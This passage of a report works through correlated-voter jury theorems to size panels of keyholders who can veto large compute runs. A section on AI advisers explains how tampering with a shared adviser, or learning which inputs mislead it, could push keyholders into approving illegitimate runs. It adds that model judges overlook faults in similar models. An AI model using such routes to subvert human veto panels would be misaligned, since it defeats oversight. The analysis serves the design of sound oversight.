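Each voter is right with probability 0.6, and both are right with probability 0.36, which is 0.6 squared, so their votes are independent. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right with probability 0.55. Deference makes each voter more competent without correlating their errors. If the same could be done for nine voters, their majority would be right with probability 0.733 instead of 0.621.

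The example is valid, but it is hard to think of an ordinary way of taking advice that would produce it. The two voters always agree when the leader is wrong, and they split more often than chance would predict when the leader is right, which exactly cancels the correlation. Still, Estlund needed only one possible case, because he was answering people who thought that a shared influence always destroys independence.

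Estlund's general condition is more useful. He calls the share of questions on which a voter agrees with the leader the voter's fidelity. He argues that when fidelity and competence are both at least one half, deference does not itself violate independence if competence is at least as high as fidelity. Suppose a voter agrees with the *New York Times* editorials seven times in ten, and the editorials are right seven times in ten. If the voter picks disagreements no better than at random, the chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58, well below the 0.7 the condition requires. To meet it, the voter has to know something about when the paper tends to go wrong, such as which commercial pressures affect it. Estlund describes this as adding some wisdom to the leader's.

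When the leader is right, agreeing with the leader and being right are the same thing, so a voter's competence and fidelity can differ only because of questions the leader gets wrong. Competence is at least as high as fidelity if the voter gets at least half of those questions right. Almost exactly the same test decides whether a large group can outvote its leader in the 1989 model. Both approaches therefore lead a designer to ask how keyholders vote when the person they trust is mistaken.

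Keyholders can pass this test without being independent, and Estlund doesn't claim otherwise. Voters of competence 0.8 who each copy an equally competent leader one time in five pass it easily, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.04. Reliance on one leader also limits how many voters can have uncorrelated errors. If n voters' errors are uncorrelated with each other, and each voter's errors have correlation r with the leader's, nr² cannot exceed one, so for nine keyholders r can be at most one third. If nine keyholders rely on one adviser more heavily than this, then however thoughtfully they disagree, their errors cannot all be uncorrelated with each other.

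*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023), a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, states in its abstract that the jury theorem can fail when a leader's opinions are reliable, so that "good leaders may be bad, while bad leaders may be good". This could happen, for example, because people have more reason to copy someone who is usually right. Nine independent keyholders of competence 0.8 are right with probability 0.980. If an adviser who is right 95% of the time joins them and they all copy her every time, that probability falls to 0.95, whereas a bad adviser whom they all ignored would do no harm.

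### Early votes and networks

Keyholders can also sway one another without a leader, as when the rest follow the first few to speak. The economists Sven Berg, in 1993, and Krishna Ladha, in 1995, modelled this as drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn starts with four balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each voter draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same kind before the next voter draws.

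Before the voting starts, each voter is right with probability 0.8, and any two voters' errors have a correlation of 1/6. If the first voter is right, the second is right with probability 5/6. If the first is wrong, this falls to 4/6, and if the first three are wrong, the fourth is right with probability 1/2. A majority vote is right with probability 0.857 for three voters, 0.881 for five and 0.902 for nine. Adding more voters can't raise this above 0.938. These voters do better than voters who follow a single leader half the time, but nine independent voters would reach 0.980.

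According to the summary in Pivato's *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (2017), groups of this kind never become infallible but remain more reliable than one person. Berg and Ladha also studied urns from which voters draw balls without putting them back. Each mistake then uses up a "wrong" ball and makes the next mistake less likely, and Condorcet's second conclusion still holds. This model would fit a panel whose members notice and correct for each other's errors, which designers would like to have but should not assume.

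A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that votes drawn from the first urn follow the same pattern as votes by people who never influence each other but share a source of information whose quality varies from case to case. Readers therefore cannot tell from records of final votes whether keyholders copied their colleagues or read the same misleading file. The difference matters because a secret first vote would help with copying, while a second file would help with a misleading source.

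Braha and de Aguiar's *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) puts the voters on a social network, where some have fixed opinions and the rest, the free voters, keep revising theirs. At each step, one free voter either keeps his current opinion or copies a randomly chosen neighbour. If everyone is connected to everyone else, the free voters' opinions eventually follow the same distribution as the votes from the urn, with fixed members in place of the original balls. Four members fixed on the right answer and one fixed on the wrong answer again give a ceiling of 0.938. With eight and two, the ceiling rises to 0.980, although the proportion is the same.

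How often the free voters copy others affects how long opinions take to settle, but not where they settle. Having more people who stick to an opinion can improve the group's accuracy, provided that most of them are right. Adding free voters who only absorb others' opinions cannot raise accuracy above the ceiling. A real panel has a deadline and may vote long before opinions settle, so the figures describe the outcome that unlimited discussion tends toward, not the likely result of one meeting.

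Pivato is more optimistic about large societies. He proves that a suitable voting rule still converges to the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This can happen when the voters' social network isn't too densely connected, and even when voters deliberate, as long as nobody is too influential. The result is encouraging for elections, but it offers very little to a panel of five or nine keyholders, who will probably all talk to one another and can easily be dominated by one confident member.

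The influence can come from outside the network too. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) groups opinion leaders with advertising and promotional campaigns because in each case many voters respond to the same message. An AI system that advises several keyholders is a similar influence. But it can answer each keyholder's questions separately, so each may see it as a private source.

### An AI adviser as the leader

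Keyholders would have good reasons to consult an AI system. The records of a large training run are long and technical, a decision may be urgent, and the system may well judge the records better than they do. Suppose each keyholder alone is right with probability 0.8, and all of them consult the same adviser, which has no vote and is right with probability 0.95. If each keyholder adopts the adviser's answer half the time, each one's competence rises to 0.875. The effect on the group depends on its size.

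| Keyholders | No adviser | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.941 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.962 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.962 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.950 |

The adviser makes panels of three or five more accurate but panels of seven or nine less accurate, even though it improves each member's individual judgment. If the nine keyholders adopted its answer 80% of the time, their panel would be right with probability 0.950, the same as the software adviser alone.

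Majority accuracy understates the danger that a shared adviser poses to a veto. Suppose five permission keys must all approve a run, and the request is illegitimate. Without the adviser, all five keyholders wrongly approve it with probability 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. With the adviser, the probability is about 1 in 260, because on the rare occasions when the adviser is wrong, each keyholder is wrong with probability 0.6. The adviser makes wrongful authorization about twelve times as likely, even though it makes every keyholder more accurate.

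These figures assume that the adviser's mistakes are accidental. Someone who can tamper with it, or who learns which inputs mislead it, can choose when it errs, without having to bribe anyone or steal a key. If the adviser recommends approving an illegitimate request, a majority of the five keyholders approves it with probability 0.683, compared with 0.058 if they judged alone.

The copying probability of one half is invented, and there are no studies of compute keyholders from which to estimate a better figure. Research on persuasion suggests that the true probability could be high. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to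 donate real money. Persuading someone to give to a charity is different from persuading an engineer that a log is genuine, so the result does not supply a value for π. But it is a reason to doubt that keyholders will discount an adviser's opinion just because they were told to.

One remedy is to use several advisers. Suppose nine keyholders form three groups of three, and each group consults a different AI system that is right with probability 0.95. If the three systems err independently, the majority of nine is right with probability 0.993, which beats both a single adviser and no adviser. Karge and colleagues note that others have argued for having several leaders instead of one, but point out that leaders who always err together are equivalent to a single leader. If the three systems always erred together, accuracy in this example would fall back to 0.962.

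Between these extremes, the three systems might give the same judgment for a shared reason in some fraction of cases and err independently in the rest. That fraction is then the error correlation between any two of them. The systems' advice makes the nine keyholders more accurate if the correlation is below about 0.4, and less accurate if it is above.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly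 correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Keyholders who consult the most accurate models may therefore be more likely to make the same mistakes, even if they use models from different companies.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They devised a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap, correcting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone, and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. They also found that a language model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. This is a particular worry for a compute veto because many requests will concern training or using a language model. An adviser similar to that model might overlook its faults, and a second adviser similar to both might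 overlook the same ones.

Both studies predate the models of 2026, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how closely two current systems agree. Designers also cannot compare the 60% figure with the limit of 0.4 above, because it measures how often two wrong answers match, and on a yes-or-no question they always do. Designers need to know how often both models are wrong about the same request, compared with how often each is wrong by itself. General-knowledge questions are a poor guide to that, so the models would have to be tested on realistic compute requests, including some with forged records.

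## Measuring how far keyholders err together

A designer can test keyholders and their advisers on realistic requests and record which ones each person gets wrong. The designer can then calculate the error correlation between any two keyholders and use the correlations to estimate roughly how much the group's size improves its accuracy. The estimate is rough because two groups with the same competence and the same correlation can differ widely in accuracy. Forty test cases may also be too few to detect a correlation between two keyholders that is large enough to matter.

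### The effective number of voters

Score each vote as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average vote is then the share of keyholders who are right, and the majority is right whenever this share is above one half. A single vote has variance p(1 − p), and two votes with error correlation ρ have covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the sum of n votes is n times that variance plus n(n − 1) times that covariance. Dividing by n² gives

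Variance of the average vote = p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the voters are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks toward zero as the group grows, which is why a large independent group is nearly always right. If ρ is positive, only the term (1 − ρ)/n shrinks, so the variance can't fall below p(1 − p)ρ however many voters join.

The average vote of m independent voters has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of voters, which is the number of independent voters whose average vote would vary as much as that of the actual group:

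Effective number of voters = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With any positive correlation, this number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Keyholders | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Much the same happens when advisers give numerical estimates instead of votes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

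When some pairs are more closely correlated than others, the average correlation over all pairs replaces ρ, so the formula can be used to compare designs. In the earlier example, nine keyholders read one file and every pair has a correlation of 0.17, so the effective number is 3.8. If the nine are split into three teams of three and each team reads a different file, a keyholder's errors are correlated with those of only two colleagues. The average correlation falls to 0.04 and the effective number rises to 6.7. Who talks to whom also affects the correlation. In the simulations in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, networks dominated by a few well-connected members produced stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly consulted their neighbours.

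Negative correlation would make the effective number larger than n. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, describe an extreme case in which exactly a bare majority is right every time, though its members change. Five such voters have a competence of only 0.6 and a correlation of −0.25. Designers can't expect much help from negative correlation. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, points out that three jurors cannot all be one another's opposites. The average correlation among n equally competent voters can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is −0.125 for nine keyholders, because a variance is never negative. The votes of people who share files and training will usually be positively correlated anyway.

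### Equal correlations, unequal groups

The effective number is a guide to group accuracy but does not determine it. A majority is wrong only when the average vote falls below one half, and the variance measures how widely the average varies, but not how often it falls that low. The table compares two panels with the same competence and error correlation. The left column shows the earlier example of keyholders who do worse on one kind of request.

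| | Competence 0.9 on half of requests, 0.6 on the rest | Competence 0.8 on 90% of requests, 0.3 on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Overall competence | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Error correlation | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Effective number, nine keyholders | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Group accuracy, nine keyholders | 0.866 | 0.892 |
| Group accuracy, unlimited keyholders | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The effective number works well for nine keyholders. Three independent voters of competence 0.75 are right with probability 0.844 and five with probability 0.896, and both panels fall between these figures. But the effective number doesn't show that one panel would approach certainty as it grew while the other would stay near 0.9. It also doesn't show that the panel with misleading requests is more accurate at nine members and stays ahead until both have nineteen.

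A result that Ladha published in 1993 explains the difference. He considered exchangeable voters, meaning that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends only on how many voters are right and not on which ones. By de Finetti's theorem, if such a group could grow without limit, its votes behave as though chance first picked a competence for the request and everyone then voted independently with that competence. Call this varying competence α. Its average is p, and its variance fixes the error correlation:

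ρ = Var(α) / [p(1 − p)]

As the group grows, the share of correct votes on each request tends to α, so group accuracy tends to the probability that α exceeds one half (ignoring requests where α is exactly one half). Dietrich and Spiekermann reached the same limit by holding every common cause fixed, while Ladha assumed only that the voters are interchangeable. Ladha also showed that under broad conditions the majority is still more accurate than a single voter, although its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

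A designer who wants to know whether more keyholders would help should therefore examine the individual requests as well as the correlation. If most of the panel was wrong about one test request in ten, α is probably below one half for requests like those, and new members with the same background will mostly repeat the mistake. The model fits less well when one keyholder leads the others or only some of them share a file, because the voters are then no longer interchangeable.

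### What a correlation guarantees

In an earlier paper, from 1992, Ladha had asked how accurate a group must be if nothing is known about its dependence except the average correlation. Arrhenius and Markström state his answer for voters of any competence. For equally competent voters with effective number m, it becomes

Group accuracy ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

This guarantee has to hold for every pattern of dependence with that correlation, including very unfavourable ones, so most groups do much better. Nine independent keyholders of competence 0.75 are right with probability 0.951, but the formula guarantees only 0.75. At a correlation of 0.2, the guarantee for nine keyholders drops to 0.536, and an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.625, still below the 0.75 of a single keyholder.

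A real group could come arbitrarily close to that last figure. If the keyholders have a competence of 0.9 on 62.5% of requests and slightly below 0.5 on the other 37.5%, their overall competence is almost exactly 0.75 and their correlation is 0.2. A very large panel of them would be right only about 62.5% of the time.

Kaniovski describes Ladha's conditions as an upper limit on the average correlation. To see where the limit comes from, require the guarantee to be at least p, so that the group is certain to do no worse than one member. Rearranging gives

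m ≥ [2p / (2p − 1)]²

To satisfy this, keyholders need an effective number of about 5 at competence 0.9, 9 at 0.75, and 36 at 0.6. Since the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, a panel of competence 0.75 cannot have Ladha's guarantee at any size if its average correlation ρ is above 1/9. Nine such keyholders have it only if their average correlation is zero or less. Few committees could rely on this guarantee, but it shows how little protection a given correlation provides by itself.

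Ladha's bound also implies that a group of fixed competence above one half becomes infallible if its average correlation tends to zero as it grows. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended this to groups whose members differ in competence and whose average competence may change as they grow. Their sufficient condition is that average competence stays above one half and that

(variance of the average vote) / (average competence − ½)²

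tends to zero. The proof is short. A majority can be wrong only if the average vote falls below its expected value by at least the distance from average competence to one half, and Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the chance of so large a shortfall is no greater than this ratio. Average competence can even drift down toward one half as less able voters join, provided that the variance shrinks fast enough.

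They also found that a group can become infallible only if, among other conditions, its average competence is at least one half plus the variance that remains in the average vote as the group grows. For equally competent voters with a fixed correlation ρ, this remaining variance is p(1 − p)ρ, where p is their competence. At competence 0.55, a group can't become infallible if the correlation is above about 0.2. At competence 0.75, even perfectly correlated voters meet the condition, although a group of them is only as accurate as one member.

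Peleg and Zamir show that groups in this gap may or may not become infallible. In one of their constructions, a little over half of the voters are always right, and the rest all vote alike and are sometimes wrong. The majority is therefore never mistaken, even though the average covariance never falls to zero. No designer could recruit such a panel, but it proves that a group can become infallible despite persistent dependence. *On Bayesian-Nash Equilibria Satisfying the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Peleg and Zamir, 2009) solves the problem completely for exchangeable voters. By the argument from de Finetti's theorem above, a group of such voters becomes infallible exactly when α is certain to exceed one half.

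### Three jurors

Small groups raise the same difficulty, and Kaniovski's example of three jurors shows it with very little algebra. Each juror has competence 0.75, and each pair has an error correlation of 0.2, so any two jurors are both right with probability 0.5625 + 0.2 × 0.1875 = 0.6. Let x be the probability that two particular jurors are right and the third is wrong. The other probabilities follow:

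All three right: 0.6 − x

One particular juror right and the other two wrong: 0.15 − x

All three wrong: x − 0.05

None of these can be negative, so x must lie between 0.05 and 0.15. There are three ways to choose the two jurors who are right, so group accuracy is (0.6 − x) + 3x = 0.6 + 2x, which ranges from 0.70 to 0.90.

| | Least accurate | Bahadur's model | Least-squares model | Most accurate |
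|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 0.550 | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
| Exactly two right | 0.150 | 0.281 | 0.366 | 0.450 |
| Exactly one right | 0.300 | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| Group accuracy | 0.700 | 0.788 | 0.844 | 0.900 |

So three jurors with these figures may do worse than one of them alone, or better than three independent jurors, who would be right with probability 0.844. Testing the jurors singly and in pairs would not show which is true, so the designer would have to count how often all three were right, or all three wrong, about the same request.

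For a veto, the group with the least accurate majority could be the safest. Suppose the figures describe illegitimate requests, and all three jurors must use their permission keys to authorize a request. The panel in the left column never authorizes an illegitimate request, because its members are never all wrong at once. The panel in the right column has the most accurate majority but authorizes one illegitimate request in ten.

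The range widens as the group grows. For nine keyholders with the same competence and correlation, the same kind of calculation puts the majority's accuracy anywhere from 0.64 to 0.99. At the lower extreme, exactly four of the nine are right on 36% of requests, so the majority is wrong, and eight or nine are right on all the others. These extremes are limits rather than forecasts, because no real panel would be so regular.

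Calculating group accuracy exactly also requires the correlations among triples, quadruples and larger sets of voters. Nine keyholders have 502 correlation coefficients, of which only 36 are for pairs. Nobody will have enough data to estimate the rest, so researchers choose a model that fills them in. Kaniovski proves a theorem for each of two models, and correlation matters under one model but not the other.

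The statistician R. R. Bahadur's model sets every correlation beyond the pairs to zero. Under it, Kaniovski's first theorem says that group accuracy equals the accuracy of independent voters plus

ρ · n(n − 1) · (½ − p) · C(n − 2, (n − 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((n − 1)/2)

For competent voters ½ − p is negative, so positive correlation lowers accuracy and negative correlation raises it. For the three jurors the term is −0.056, which lowers accuracy from 0.844 to 0.788. Kaniovski also finds that adding voters can lower accuracy until the group reaches a certain size, after which it raises accuracy.

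Bahadur's model can't hold the correlation fixed as the group grows, so that last result doesn't offer a way past the accuracy ceiling. With all higher correlations at zero, ρ can't exceed 2/(n − 1). At competence 0.75 and correlation 0.2, the model works for nine voters, but for eleven it assigns a negative probability to exactly eight of them being right. The correlation has to shrink toward zero as more voters are added. Keyholders who all read the same file don't become less correlated as more of them join, so the model can't describe them.

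Kaniovski's other theorem concerns the least-squares model, which uses the distribution closest to independence, by sum of squared differences, among those with the required competence and correlation. Under this model, the accuracy of a simple majority does not depend on ρ. Correlation makes lopsided votes more common and narrow ones rarer, and the effects on the majority's accuracy cancel exactly. The cancellation requires equal competence and a simple majority, so it would fail with a higher threshold. Like Bahadur's model, the formula can produce impossible results. With five jurors of competence 0.75 and correlation 0.2, it gives a slightly negative probability that exactly two are right. The theorem is a poor reason to ignore correlation, but it supports Kaniovski's view that pairwise correlations alone are little help in predicting how much accuracy a group will lose.

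### Estimating correlation from test cases

Estimating even the correlation between two keyholders' errors takes a lot of data. Suppose two keyholders judge the same 40 requests and each misjudges 10. They would both misjudge an average of 40 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 2.5 requests if their errors were independent, and 4 if their errors had a correlation of 0.2.

This difference is too small to show that the keyholders' errors are dependent. Two independent keyholders with ten errors each would share four or more of them about one time in five. They would share five or more about one time in twenty, so the usual statistical standard requires at least five shared errors, an estimated correlation of 0.33, as evidence of dependence. The estimate is also coarse, since a single shared error changes it by 0.13. A designer would need roughly 200 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation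 of 0.2, and about 1,500 to measure it to within 0.05.

Pooling the whole panel helps a great deal. Nine keyholders form 36 pairs, and the designer can estimate their average correlation from V, the variance in the number of keyholders who are wrong about each request:

Average ρ = [V / (np(1 − p)) − 1] / (n − 1)

If each of the nine keyholders errs on a quarter of requests, V would be 1.7 if their errors were independent and 4.4 at an average correlation of 0.2. Over 40 requests, independent keyholders would rarely produce a variance above 2.4, so 40 requests are usually enough to detect correlation at this level, but not to identify which members are responsible. To identify them, the designer has to ask who shares a source or an adviser and then test the suspected pairs on more requests.

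A mixture of easy and hard requests is enough to correlate keyholders' errors, so the designer should estimate the correlation separately for legitimate and illegitimate requests. Illegitimate requests matter most for a compute veto, but they will usually be scarcer, and the designer may have to invent them.

The correlation between keyholders' errors is harder to measure when they err rarely. If two keyholders each err on 2 of 40 requests, the estimated correlation is −0.05 when they share no errors and 0.47 when they share one. Independent keyholders with the same number of errors would share at least one about 10% of the time, so an estimate of 0.47 is weak evidence that their errors are correlated.

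Measuring how far people err together requires knowing the correct answers. When experts estimate quantities, researchers can record whether each estimate was above or below the true value and correlate those records across experts. Court decisions are less useful, because two judges who usually vote alike may both be right, and there is seldom an independent way to check. Errors in software are easier to identify, because programmers can run a program on as many cases as they like and compare its output with that of a trusted version.

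### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers who build safety-critical software sometimes use N-version programming, in which separate programmers each write a program from the same specification and the system adopts the majority's output. The expected benefit depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

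The researchers asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult any reference book but not each other. To be accepted, each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

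The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed on all of those tests too. If the two had failed independently, they would be expected to fail together less than once in the whole experiment. Their error correlation was 0.59. Many other pairs never failed together, and the average correlation implied by the counts, using the same method as for the nine keyholders, was only about 0.02.

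Even an average that low matters when failures are rare. A single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average. If the programs failed independently, at least two of three picked at random from the 27 would fail together about once in a million tests. Knight and Leveson's counts give a rate of about 37 in a million. Voting among three programs would still have made failure about 19 times rarer, so the redundancy was well worth having, but with independent failures it would have been more than 600 times rarer.

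The shared failures came partly from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The cosine mistake made more than one program fail on the same test only eight times, so a shared misunderstanding need not produce many shared failures.

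In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so using separate universities did not prevent shared faults. The researchers doubted that the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so people working alone make mistakes in the same places. Keyholders in different countries who have to interpret the same difficult log could easily do the same.

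Knight and Leveson cautioned against extending their result too far, since it concerns one application, the programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. Some of the method's proponents objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what the experiment had done. Interest in the method has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But versions from similar models may fail together for the same reasons as the AI advisers discussed earlier.

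Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment could show that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems. They added that subjective arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A panel of keyholders has the same problem at much lower levels of reliability, because people judge requests far more slowly than programs run tests. To be 95% confident that the keyholders would unanimously approve fewer than one illegitimate request in a thousand, a designer would have to test them on about 3,000 such requests and see no unanimous approvals.

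## Choosing the number of keyholders

Suppose tests suggest that keyholders judge 75% of requests correctly and that their errors have an average correlation of 0.2. The first few keyholders then improve the group's accuracy considerably, later ones add very little, and in some cases extra keyholders reduce it. The designer still has reason to appoint a few more than accuracy alone would justify, because some may be absent or bribed.

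### Accuracy by size

Competence and correlation alone don't determine group accuracy, so the designer also needs a model of how competence varies between requests. A common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family for quantities between zero and one. Beta(3,1) has the right average, 0.75, and implies an error correlation of exactly 0.2. It puts the chance that competence is below x at x³, so keyholders are more likely to be wrong than right on one request in eight, and their competence is above 0.9 on 27% of requests.

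With this distribution, the probability that exactly h of n voters are right is 3(h + 1)(h + 2) / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)]. Adding up the cases in which a majority is right gives, for odd n,

Group accuracy = 7/8 − 3/[8(n + 2)]

The table compares these voters with independent voters of the same competence. Each "gain" is what the last two voters added.

| Keyholders | Independent | Gain | Correlation 0.2 | Gain |
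|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | | 0.750 | |
| 3 | 0.844 | 0.094 | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.896 | 0.053 | 0.821 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.929 | 0.033 | 0.833 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 0.951 | 0.022 | 0.841 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 0.983 | 0.007 | 0.853 | 0.003 |
| 101 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.871 | 0.000 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | | 0.875 | |

Nine correlated keyholders are slightly less accurate than three independent ones, and no number of correlated keyholders can match the accuracy of five independent ones. Going from one correlated keyholder to nine raises accuracy by about nine percentage points, and more than half of that gain comes from adding the first two.

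The result depends heavily on the correlation. The next table keeps competence at 0.75 and uses other beta distributions to vary the correlation.

| Keyholders | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.800 | 0.774 |
| 5 | 0.852 | 0.821 | 0.783 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.833 | 0.787 |
| 9 | 0.885 | 0.841 | 0.790 |
| 15 | 0.907 | 0.853 | 0.794 |
| Unlimited | 0.947 | 0.875 | 0.800 |

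Seven keyholders whose votes have a correlation of 0.1 are as accurate as 101 with a correlation of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.4, three keyholders provide about half of the improvement over a single keyholder that any number could provide. Halving the correlation, where possible, usually improves accuracy more than doubling the number of keyholders.

### Seats and institutions

Recruiting keyholders from separate institutions can reduce the correlation between their votes. Colleagues share training, managers and sources, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of strangers. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between members of the same institution and 0.1 between members of different ones. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the correlations for compute keyholders. The table gives each panel's effective number of voters and its accuracy at competence 0.75.

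| Panel | Average correlation | Effective number | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from one body | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.775 |
| One from each of three bodies | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.819 |
| Three from each of three bodies | 0.2 | 3.5 | about 0.84 |
| One from each of nine bodies | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.885 |

Three people from separate bodies are more accurate than nine from one body. In fact they are more accurate than any number from one body, because at a correlation of 0.5 the effective number can't exceed 2 and accuracy can't exceed 0.781. (The third row's accuracy is approximate because the beta model assumes that every pair has the same correlation.)

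If a panel already has one keyholder from each of three bodies, adding one from each of two new bodies raises accuracy by more than three percentage points. Adding two more from each existing body raises it by only about two points and takes six people instead of two. So the number of suitable institutions may limit the panel more than the number of suitable people does. The institutions also have to be separate in practice. If three national regulators all rely on one laboratory's evaluation, the correlation between their votes may be much closer to 0.5 than to 0.1.

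### When a smaller group is more accurate

In the beta model, extra keyholders always raise group accuracy slightly, but with a different pattern of errors and nearly the same correlation, they can eventually lower it. Suppose keyholders have a competence of 0.85 on 80% of requests and 0.35 on the other 20%. Their overall competence is again 0.75, and their correlation is 0.21. Group accuracy rises from 0.808 with three keyholders to 0.826 with five and 0.830 with seven, then falls to 0.822 with fifteen and 0.800 with 101.

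Larger groups do better on the easy requests and worse on the difficult ones, and the best size is where these effects balance. Let e be the share of easy requests, p₁ the competence on easy requests and p₂ the competence on difficult ones. Applying Grossi's formula for two extra voters to each kind of request, the change in accuracy from n to n + 2 keyholders is

C(n, m) · { e(2p₁ − 1)[p₁(1 − p₁)]ᵐ − (1 − e)(1 − 2p₂)[p₂(1 − p₂)]ᵐ }

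where m is again the smallest majority of n. The first term is the gain on easy requests and the second is the loss on difficult ones. If p₁ is further above one half than p₂ is below it, the first term shrinks faster as m grows, so the loss must eventually exceed the gain. This happens when m passes

ln{ e(2p₁ − 1) / [(1 − e)(1 − 2p₂)] } / ln{ p₂(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁)] }

If j is the largest whole number below this value, the best group has 2j + 1 members, or one member if the value is below 1. In the example the value is 3.86, so j is 3 and the best group has seven members.

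Mirta Galesic, Daniel Barkoczi and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos used this kind of model to argue for small committees. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018), expert groups face mostly easy tasks and a few surprisingly difficult ones, and usually can't tell in advance which are which. A moderately sized group drawn at random from a larger crowd can then be more accurate than either the whole crowd or an individual. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, explains that a small group is a noisier sample of expert opinion, so it is sometimes right by chance when most experts are wrong.

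*Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017) gives experts' average accuracy on easy and difficult tasks in four fields. The table shows the best group size for three possible shares of easy tasks, calculated from these figures with the formula above.

| Field | Accuracy on easy tasks | Accuracy on difficult tasks | Best size, 60% easy | Best size, 80% easy | Best size, 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
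| Elections | 0.88 | 0.34 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.41 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| Economics | 0.86 | 0.43 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| General knowledge | 0.86 | 0.38 | 5 | 7 | 9 |

These sizes broadly fit her conclusion that, if surprising mistakes are possible, five to nine members can do as well as a larger team or better. They are also close to the sizes of many real committees. She reports that central bank boards usually have 5 to 12 members and that juries in most countries have 6 to 15.

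The best sizes need two caveats. First, accuracy changes very little near the peak. For election forecasters, when 80% of tasks are easy, it is 0.833 with five members and 0.829 with nine, a difference too small to justify rejecting a nine-member panel. Second, a task counts as difficult if most experts get it wrong, which is known only afterwards. If few experts attempted each task, some tasks will have counted as difficult by chance, and the true best size may be larger.

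Galesic says that a moderate group size is best if experts' competence is further above one half on easy tasks than it is below one half on difficult ones, and the average expert does better than chance. The second condition isn't quite strong enough. The earlier keyholders, with a competence of 0.95 on 60% of requests and 0.35 on the rest, meet both conditions, yet even three of them are slightly less accurate than one.

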